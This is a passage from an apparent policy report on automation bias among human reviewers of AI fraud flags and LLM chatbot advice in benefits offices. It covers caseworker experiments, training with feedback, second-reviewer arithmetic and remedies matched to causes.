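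A typical explanation of a fraud flag is closer to the written directions for the mazes. A reviewer who reads "Recent change of address; two earlier advances" learns what influenced the score but has nothing to check. If the explanation showed the payroll entry beside the employer's letter, with both dates highlighted, she could see a contradiction in seconds. This works only if the contradicting letter is in the file, whereas the maze walls were always on the page.

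### Language-model assistants for caseworkers

The meal and maze tasks help isolate a mechanism, but they differ greatly from the work of a benefits office. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food assistance but do not decide on the applications. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the others saw a chatbot's suggestion for every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

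Caseworkers on their own answered 49% of the questions correctly. They averaged 70% with the chatbot and 76% with its most accurate versions. For 35 of the questions, the researchers could compare the effects of right and wrong suggestions. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, shows how accurate the chatbot must be before it helps more than it harms.

| Questions | No chatbot | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
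|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

On easy questions, a right suggestion raises accuracy by about 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 45, so a chatbot must be right about 81% of the time to break even (45 ÷ (45 + 10)). That figure is rough because the experiment had only four easy questions. The real chatbot on which the researchers based the experiment got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right, but only 76% of a smaller set when it had to answer in its own words. It would clearly help with hard questions, but it might do harm on easy ones unless it makes fewer mistakes on them.

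This suggests a remedy that the researchers did not test. An office could give staff the assistant for unusual questions but have them answer routine ones before consulting it, because a wrong suggestion does most to override what staff know when the question is routine. It could identify the routine questions by asking a few caseworkers to answer a set without help.

Staff would not make this distinction by themselves. The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its true accuracy (0.04), and they followed a poor chatbot about as readily as a good one. Their years of experience made little difference to their scores. Gosciak and colleagues recommend exploring whether to show staff the chatbot's overall accuracy, calibrated confidence scores, and word-for-word quotations from the policy manual. They are more doubtful about warnings, which may also make people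 distrust correct answers.

Quotations are promising because they make checking easier. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people who saw citations rated a chatbot's correct statements as more accurate than people who saw no explanation, which would help with under-reliance. But to catch an error, the reviewer has to open the passage and read it, and 37% of the caseworkers in Los Angeles failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions closely. Citations also can't reveal what a summary leaves out, such as a claimant's disability, because there is no sentence to attach a citation to. The office could instead require the reviewer to check a short list of facts, including disability, against the original file.

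Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of the same chatbot in real work, during which use tended to decline. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, the developer reports that accuracy improved particularly for newer staff. An office that offers advice only on request should therefore check who still asks for it after three months. If new staff ask most often, they will also see most of the chatbot's wrong answers.

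### Training on real mistakes

Telling people about automation bias is the cheapest form of training and probably the weakest. Green's review found that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than lessons about bias did. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that suppliers may try to meet the Act's awareness duty by just putting a notice in the manual. It also warns that overseers may overcorrect and learn to reject too much.

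Training should teach reviewers where the system they use goes wrong. Staff can collect closed cases in which the office later established the truth, with correct and incorrect flags in the same proportion as in reviewers' daily work. Reviewers decide each case, then immediately learn the answer and see which document would have settled it. The office can also plant test cases in ordinary work for the same purpose, as is done with airport screeners, if it tells reviewers the result the same day.

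There is some indirect evidence that feedback reduces over-reliance. Participants in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* learned after every answer whether they had been right. In the book review task, people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes, and explanations did not make them more likely to accept wrong advice. One participant stopped following the AI after two wrong answers and began reading every review carefully. The researchers suggest that seeing clear mistakes taught people to rely on the AI less, though the book review task also differed from the other tasks in other ways.

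A trainer who shows staff only a system's absurd mistakes may persuade them to ignore a system that is usually right. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier research in which people thought a model less accurate if its errors were on tasks described as easy. General scepticism can also lead to mistakes. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), trust in a chatbot lowered people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong but raised it when the chatbot was right. It would be more useful for reviewers to know where the system tends to fail, for example that it is reliable on duplicate claims but often wrong about people on weekly pay.

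Reviewers should also keep practising without the system. Spatola reports from his own research that people came to rely more on assistance that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. An office could hide the output for one file in twenty, which would also provide a comparison group for measuring reliance. This need not slow the work, since the caseworkers in Los Angeles took about as long per question with the chatbot (37 seconds) as without it (38 seconds). But if the system improves decisions, the claimants in those files would lose the benefit, so practising on closed cases would be fairer. Four half-days of this a year would take three reviewers about 45 hours in total.

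### A second reviewer

A second official is expensive, so most offices would send her only the claims the first official refuses. In this illustration, 1,600 of the 6,500 flags are correct and 4,900 are wrong. Each official, working alone, refuses 80% of the correctly flagged claims and clears 60% of the wrongly flagged ones.

| Arrangement | Correct claims refused | Wrong claims refused |
|---|---|---|
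| One reviewer | 1,960 | 1,280 |
| A second decides independently, and both must refuse | 784 | 1,024 |
| As above, but a third settles disagreements | 1,254 | 1,229 |
| The second sees the first decision and usually agrees | 1,568 | 1,216 |

(The last row assumes that she overturns 20% of the mistaken refusals and 5% of the sound ones.)

An independent second reviewer prevents 60% of the mistaken refusals. She also lets more wrong claims through, which leaves the office well short of a target of refusing 80% of them. A third official catches most of these extra wrong claims but brings back some of the mistaken refusals. The second review covers 3,240 files and takes about 2,430 hours, or one and a half full-time posts, whether or not the reviewer judges the files independently.

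The second row is optimistic because it assumes that the two officials miss different errors. If a third of the wrong flags rest on false data that nothing in the file contradicts, both officials will miss all of those. A reviewer who clears 60% of wrong flags overall must then clear 90% of the rest, so a second reviewer with the same skill would raise the total to only 66%, not 84%. An extra phone call would do more than a second reviewer to help claimants whose flags rest on such data.

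Each reviewer may also rely on the other. The first takes less care because a colleague will check her work, and the second assumes that the first has already looked. If the first now clears only 50% of the wrong flags and the second catches a fifth of the rest, together they clear 60%, the same as one careful reviewer did alone. To avoid this, the office should keep the second review blind, change the pairs regularly, and plant some mistaken refusals to see whether the second official catches them.

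### When a remedy goes too far

Raees and Papangelis note that several common remedies have reduced appropriate reliance or, at best, left it unchanged. The meal experiment suggests why. The forcing designs helped people greatly when the advice was wrong, but overall accuracy at picking out the ingredient hardly changed (57%, compared with 56%). These averages imply that, when the advice was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with the forcing designs, compared with 72% when they saw the advice at once. The five-point difference may be partly chance, but Vasconcelos and colleagues also read the study as showing less reliance on correct advice.

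On these figures, forcing people to think first improves accuracy only if the advice is wrong more than about one time in five. An office where 75% of flags are wrong should gain a lot of accuracy. One where 3% are wrong would lose accuracy if it did this for every flag, so it might do it only for flags with low confidence scores. The caseworkers in Los Angeles already relied too little on the advice. Even when every suggestion was right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

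A second review that takes three days leaves an honest claimant without money for three more days, so the office should set a deadline after which it pays the claim and continues checking.

Forcing designs require more effort from reviewers. Participants in the meal experiment found them more complex than advice shown immediately. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, the designs significantly helped only people who enjoy demanding mental work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental workload and reduce performance. If an office adds a delay, a written reason and a confidence score all at once, reviewers may complete all three without much thought.

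Tedium builds up over months, which short experiments miss. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their corrections changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and they liked sharing examples with one another. But no change to the interface removed their doubt about whether the work mattered. Eight tutors are too few to generalise from, but a benefits office could easily tell reviewers each month which of their overrides led to a corrected record or a change in the model.

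The office should introduce one remedy at a time to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers, and compare how often each half accepts wrong flags and rejects right ones. If both halves accept fewer wrong flags, something besides the remedy has changed.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Much of the evidence comes from people with little stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with signs of automation bias, five of which used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks. The four studies without such signs all used experts on tasks from their own work. Expertise may not be enough, though, because the caseworkers in Los Angeles knew the field and wrong suggestions still misled them. The ratings below give most weight to randomised tests on work that resembles a reviewer's.

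| Why reviewers follow wrong output | Remedy to try first | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the file contradicts it | A document or call from outside the claim data | Strong in logic; few direct tests |
| They have too little time | More reviewers, or a higher threshold for flags | Weak; mostly argument and indirect findings |
| Overriding takes more work than agreeing | The same short written reason for both | Moderate; randomised tests, but not on officials |
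| Overriding brings trouble from managers | Protection for justified overrides, and checks on reasoning | Weak; case histories and commentary |
| They see the output before they have formed a view | A first decision, a delay, or advice on request | Moderate for reducing over-reliance; little or no gain in overall accuracy |
| They can't tell which outputs are doubtful | Tested confidence scores | Mixed; no help when the data are false |
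| Checking takes as long as doing the task | Links to the exact evidence | Moderate in mazes; weak in casework |
| They never learn when they were wrong | Real failures and planted cases, with prompt feedback | Promising but indirect |
| They have lost practice at judging alone | Regular cases without the output | Weak |
| One careful person still misses too much | A second reviewer who decides independently | Strong in arithmetic if their errors differ; untested in the experiments above |
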